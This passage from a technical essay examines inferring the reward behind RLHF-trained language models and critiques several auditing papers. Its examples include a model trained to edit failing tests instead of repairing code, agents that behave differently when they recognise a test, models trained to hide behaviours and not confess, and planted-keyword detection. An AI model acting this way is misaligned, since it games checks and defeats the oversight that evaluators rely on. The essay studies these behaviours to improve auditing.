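Other methods choose which demonstrations to request. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing whole trajectories by information gain produced narrower posteriors and better apprentices in simulated grids. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that while a learned policy still has a significant chance of choosing badly, there is a state where observing the expert's action yields at least a minimum expected information gain. That information is about whether the policy is good. Further demonstrations in an environment cannot distinguish between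 two rewards that lead to the same policy there.

*ASBI* chooses real actions for a robot to tune its simulator. It shows how to estimate information gain without a likelihood. An NPE network takes the action as an extra input, and the posterior it estimates replaces the true posterior in the formula for U. After each real observation, the posterior becomes the prior for the next round. Every round brings new data, so the method does not count the same evidence twice.

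In a test problem, the robot's action ξ produced the observation

x = θ₁ exp(3 − ξ) + θ₂ξ + noise

One action gives only a linear relation between θ₁ and θ₂, much like the ridge between w₁ and w₂. The method first chose ξ = 5, where the coefficient is 5 for θ₂ and only 0.14 for θ₁. It then chose three actions near zero, where the coefficient for θ₁ is between 12 and 33. Predictions of the result of ξ = 0 from the final posteriors had an average error of 1.95, compared with 6.35 when the robot chose actions at random.

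The method requires many simulations. In a task with two colliding boxes, it simulated 500 parameter sets at each of 41 speeds in every round, or 123,000 simulations over six rounds for a single pair of boxes. It also looks only one action ahead and assumes that the simulator matches the real world exactly.

Some rewards depend on what the agent has already done, such as whether a robot has collected a parcel before reaching the customer. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) represents such a task as a reward machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a solver searches for a machine that satisfies them all.

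They prove that histories of length |S|u² are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of stages. With 100 states and at most three stages, that is 900 steps. Their active version saves data by requesting extensions of particular trajectories. It chooses these extensions without calculating information gain, and it recovers the stages but cannot distinguish between machines that produce the same policy. The evaluator would still need another environment to tell those machines apart.

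### A network for several episodes

A network trained on one episode in one environment cannot use this evidence. To accept several episodes, its training has to change:

1. Draw a reward from the prior, and draw several environments, including different starting states.
2. Plan and simulate an episode in each environment with the same reward.
3. Encode each episode together with a description of its environment.
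4. Add up the codes, and pass the total and the number of episodes to the flow.

Adding the codes makes the order of the episodes irrelevant. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) uses an encoder that ignores order in this way, and tests networks on more observations than they were trained on. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) also adds one contribution per observation, but returns a normal distribution, which cannot have two separate peaks.

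With 500,000 training rewards and five environments each, the simulator has to plan and run 2.5 million episodes. Simulating 50,000 rewards in the same ten environments takes only 500,000 episodes, and the network can then train on random selections of five environments. Ten environments give 252 such selections, but there are only a tenth as many rewards, and the network may memorise them.

Another option is to train on single episodes and combine their posteriors afterwards:

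p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(w)¹⁻ⁿ × p(w | x₁) × … × p(w | xₙ)

The first factor removes the extra copies of the prior. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a similar approach for diffusion models, which turn noise into posterior samples in many small steps, but the combination is exact only at the last step. Small errors could also matter a lot for rewards, because each environment may leave a long ridge of possible weights and the answer lies where the ridges cross. That crossing may be far out on both ridges, where the network had few training examples.

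If the evaluator has full records of the episodes, MCMC avoids the problem because the log-likelihoods from different environments can be added. MCMC needs a policy network that takes both the reward and the environment as inputs. If this network missed a strategy in training, even the most informative test could give the wrong answer.

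## Applying the procedure to a language model

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. RLHF is a promising case for reward inference because a known formula links the reward to the finished language model and can serve as the planner.

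### What the training reveals about the reward

RLHF usually maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a copy from before this stage. The second term averages to β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so researchers call this KL-regularised training. It keeps the model close to the reference, and more so when β is large. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the solution:

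π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

An observer with access to both models can calculate the first term, up to the scale β, but not the second, because adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes Z(x) without changing the model. The observer can therefore infer how much more reward one response earns than another to the same prompt, but not how rewards compare between prompts.

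Suppose a prompt asks for a repair to a program that fails its tests. The reference model repairs the program in 99% of attempts and edits the tests instead in 1%. After training, the figures are 90% and 10%. The odds of editing the tests rather than repairing the program have risen by a factor of 11, so the reward for editing the tests is higher than the reward for repairing the program by β log 11, or 2.4β. An evaluator who saw only the trained model would not know how rare test-editing was before training. If they assumed an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent, they would conclude that editing the tests was worth 2.2 temperature units less than repairing the program.

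The reward inferred with this formula also reflects only what training changed. If both models edited the tests in 10% of attempts, the inferred difference would be zero, although users would have just as much reason to worry.

The missing constant for each prompt is harmless when a model writes a single reply, because the model does not choose its prompts. But an agent's actions partly determine what it reads next. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the formula to whole trajectories, multiplying the reference model's probability by exp(total reward/β). If every action's outcome is deterministic, comparing the two models gives each trajectory's total reward, up to a constant for each starting point. This comparison doesn't show how the total is divided between steps, so it can't rule out potential shaping.

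This assumes that training reached the best possible model. Real training runs stop earlier, so the inferred reward describes the change in behaviour and may differ from the reward the developer used.

### Comparing outputs before and after training

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, and then tried to recover the reward. They represented the reward as a linear function of a model's internal representation of a text, and fitted it so that non-toxic outputs from the trained model scored higher than toxic outputs from the original model.

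The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly as toxic or non-toxic. With the smaller model, RLHF on the inferred reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while RLHF on the true reward cut it to 6.7%.

But the researchers sorted the training texts by toxicity, which gave the method much of the information it was supposed to infer. The larger model yielded the more accurate classifier even though its own training had hardly changed its behaviour, lowering the probability of toxic output from 23.7% to 22.2%. Behaviour did matter somewhat, since accuracy fell to 50% when the small model had been through a bad RLHF run.

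Joselowitz and colleagues also saw the ambiguity directly. Eight versions of the inferred reward, from different stages of one fitting run, classified sentences about equally well but assigned them very different numbers. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They consider this a strength, because the versions could reflect the variety of human preferences. I find that hard to accept, since all eight came from one model trained on one reward, so their differences show what the data did not determine about that reward.

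*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that does not require knowing in advance what the reward is about. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the reference model, and trains a network to pick out the trained model's response. Both Z(x) and the reference probabilities cancel from this task. In the example above, if one response edits the tests and another repairs the program, the odds are 11 to 1 that the test-editing response came from the trained model, as a reward difference of 2.4β predicts.

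Beigi and colleagues tested their method on a seven-billion-parameter model trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. A GPT-4 judge compared the outputs of models retrained on the inferred rewards with those of the original trained models, and preferred the retrained models' outputs 46 to 49% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change. Their method returns a single reward and does not measure how different the others could be.

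### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a posterior instead. They work with open models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and train each one by RLHF to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each prompt they collect a short output o⁺ from the trained model and another, o⁻, from the original. The inferred reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of numbers that represents the text and θ holds one weight for each number. The prior on every weight is a normal distribution with mean zero, and the likelihood of a pair is

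P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

with α fixed in advance. Bou and colleagues introduce this as a standard model of noisy preferences. It is also the probability that o⁺ is the output from the trained model, provided that α is 1/β and training reached its optimum, so it suits KL-regularised models better than their own justification suggests.

The exact posterior has no simple formula. They approximate it with a diagonal Gaussian, a normal distribution in which every weight varies independently, and fit it by minimising the reverse divergence KL(q ‖ p). These are the results for the two Llama models, after a further test with a reward for helpfulness:

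| Task | Parameters | Trained model's output scored higher | AUROC for single texts | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.83 | −897 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 | −778 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 | −1,184 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text gets a higher inferred reward than a randomly chosen bad one. The log-determinant measures the posterior's volume on a logarithmic scale.

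An accuracy of 75% is better than it looks, because both models usually write harmless text. On high-risk prompts, the original models produced toxic text 12 to 26% of the time, and most of the trained models did so 2% of the time or less. At rates of 26% and 2%, a perfect yes-or-no test for toxicity would pick the trained model's output in only 62% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the audited pairs were similar, the inferred reward must also respond to degrees of toxicity, or to some other difference between the models.

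The predicted probabilities for pairs were well calibrated, with an average error of three to five percentage points. This checks only the predictions, and the weights could still be wrong. The toxicity classifier is not a linear function of φ(o), so there is no true θ against which to check the credible intervals.

### Whether more rounds make the reward identifiable

Bou and colleagues split their pairs into five equal rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They compare the result with a single round on the one-billion-parameter model:

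| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's output scored higher | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to θ | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

They conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability", but exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the data are batched. Suppose an unknown quantity has a prior variance of 1 and each measurement has a noise variance of 1. The posterior precision then depends only on the number of measurements. It is 11 after ten measurements and 51 after 50, whether the 50 arrive together or in five batches of ten.

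Bou and colleagues do not say whether the single-round run used all the pairs or one fifth of them. If it used one fifth, the table shows that more data narrow a posterior, as they would with any method. If it used all of them, the two posteriors should have been nearly the same, and the gap must come from the approximation or the fitting. The five-round version also had 15,000 fitting steps, compared with 3,000 for the single-round version. A fair comparison would give both versions the same pairs and fit each until its posterior stopped changing.

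The drop in log-determinant is also small for each weight. The smaller Llama model's representation has 2,048 numbers, each with its own reward weight, so a drop of 701 is 0.34 per weight. The typical standard deviation is only 16% lower after five rounds than after one. Bou and colleagues also take the larger model's lower log-determinant as a sign that rewards become more identifiable with scale. But that model has 4,096 weights, so its log-determinant per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. With the same prior, the larger model's posterior is therefore wider for a typical weight.

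Even a real fall in volume would not show that the data had separated equivalent rewards. The warehouse robot makes a useful test, because its behaviour reveals only that its weights on shelved and counted boxes, θ₁ and θ₂, add up to 2. Give each weight a prior standard deviation of 1, and suppose the data measure the sum to within 0.1:

| | Log-determinant | θ₁ | Probability that θ₁ is below 0.5 |
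|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0 ± 1 | 69% |
| Exact posterior | −5.3 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 24% |
| Best diagonal Gaussian | −9.2 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | less than one in a million |

The data do not constrain θ₁ − θ₂, but the exact posterior still loses most of its volume because it is a long, thin ridge. The diagonal Gaussian cannot lie along the ridge, so under the reverse divergence it shrinks until it fits inside and gives a precise value for each weight. Below 0.5, the robot would usually choose to trick the camera, so the approximation would hide the possibility that the evaluator wants to know about. The numbers in a language model's representation are usually correlated, so such ridges are likely.

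In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), the same group, try another way to reduce the ambiguity. They look for pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and require the preferred output to score higher by a margin M. They prove that this leaves a smaller set of acceptable rewards. However, if a reward puts the right output ahead by 0.1 and M is 1, multiplying the reward by ten satisfies the margin without changing the order of any two outputs. The set can therefore shrink without revealing anything more about which outputs the model's reward favours.

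### Planted words and retraining

Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the posterior could help an auditor identify the resulting outputs. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.58. The average inferred reward had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the inferred reward had one of 0.86 to 0.88.

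This is a useful warning signal, but it may depend little on reward inference. With a diagonal Gaussian, the variance of a text's reward is the sum of σᵢ²φᵢ² over the weights, which is large for any text with an unusual representation. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data. An auditor could calculate that distance without inferring a reward, but their comparison did not include it as an alternative. Spotting the planted words also does not show that the trained model's reward depends on them.

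The strongest evidence for the inferred reward comes from retraining the original model with the posterior mean as its reward. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward when the posterior came from any of rounds two to five. When it came from round one, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

Bou and colleagues blame the failure on poor identification in round one. This is plausible, because neither of the two original models would often have written such fragments, so the pairs contained little evidence about their reward. But retraining used only the posterior mean, so the later rounds must have succeeded because more data or more fitting improved that mean. The narrower posterior played no direct part. Retraining also can't distinguish between rewards that are equivalent in the retraining environment.

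### What is easier than with drivers

An evaluator with access to a language model can gather more evidence than a traffic engineer who has one recording of a driver and has to guess what kind of simulator produced it. The evaluator can run the model thousands of times on the same prompt, place it in new environments, and often compare it with the model it was trained from. The developer can also train more copies on known rewards.

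The audit by Bou and colleagues is not amortised, because every new model needs new pairs and a new fit. An amortised version would need examples from many models with different rewards, but the KL-regularised formula offers a shortcut that avoids training each one:

1. Sample a large number of responses to fixed prompts from the reference model.
2. Draw reward weights w from the prior and score every response.
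3. For each prompt, resample the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(r_w(x, y)/β). The result imitates a model trained on w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and train a network to infer w from the resampled responses.

In the test-editing example, about ten of 1,000 reference responses would edit the tests. With a reward difference of 2.4β, each of these ten gets 11 times the weight of a repair, so they make up 110/1,100 = 10% of the new sample, as they should.

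The shortcut fails for behaviour that the reference model almost never produces. If that model edited the tests once in 100,000 attempts, the sample would probably contain no examples to reweight. The evaluator should train a few models on known rewards to check how closely actual training follows the formula.

When there are only a few reward weights, the same reference samples can be used to estimate Z(x) and therefore the likelihood, so MCMC is also possible. Suppose the trained model edits the tests in 10 out of 100 attempts and the reference rate is known to be 1%. Then the reward difference is between about 1.8β and 3.0β, with 95% confidence.

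### What is harder

A driver in the IDM has five parameters with agreed meanings, but researchers have not agreed on such a list for a language model. Bou and colleagues use thousands of weights, most of which mean nothing on their own, while Beigi and colleagues use a whole network and then break its score into features that people can label. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program and improve the program until it explains expert trajectories. The paper applies this method to simulated robots and to tasks on an Android phone. An evaluator can read such a program and look for worrying lines, but many different programs will fit the same trajectories.

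Long tasks are a problem for the shortcut above. If a reward makes each of 100 actions in a successful episode 10% more likely, the whole episode becomes about 14,000 times as likely. A few thousand episodes from the reference model might then include none like those the trained model usually produces. The evaluator would have to resample during the episode or train a policy that takes the reward as an input.

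An AI agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas drivers filmed from a drone have no reason to change how they drive. In a decision process, the signs of a test are part of the state, so episodes that contain them, however many there are, may reveal nothing about the agent's reward in states without them. The evaluator therefore needs records of ordinary use, or tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use.

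Developers can also train a model to hide what it has learned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Better training against confession made the behaviours harder for an automated investigator to find.

### Networks trained on many agents

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains one network on many simulated agents, then uses it to infer new agents' goals from partial trajectories. It compares the network with a Bayesian method that uses a Boltzmann likelihood. After half an episode, the network identified the right goal 36% of the time and the Bayesian method 35%. After 90% of the episode, the Bayesian method reached 68%, while the network reached only 56% even with the whole episode. The Bayesian method's advantage when more evidence was available is a reason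 to keep an explicit likelihood where one exists.

For language models, the closest counterpart to amortised inference starts from the model's weights instead of its behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the method. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one base model, each to change its behaviour in a known way. They then train an adapter, a small add-on, so that any copy with it attached correctly answers questions about how its behaviour changed. They attach the same adapter to a new copy and ask it the same questions.

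Training raises the log-probability of the correct answer, as in NPE, but the answer is a sentence instead of a set of parameters. Sampling many answers might therefore approximate a posterior whose prior is the mix of changes among the training copies. An evaluator could check the calibration of these samples on copies held out from training.

The adapter can be very small. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), adding a single fixed vector at one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model multiplied its rate of successful reports by 2.4. The paper interprets this as a sign that the base model already had most of the ability needed to make such reports. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains adapters on artificial changes with known properties, which makes the answers easy to score. In all this work, the answers describe behaviour, such as agreeing more often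 with the user, and several rewards could still explain any behaviour that a model correctly reports.

These methods also need correct labels, as does any network trained on agents with known rewards. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. A developer who labels training agents with the rewards they were meant to learn could likewise give some of them the wrong label.
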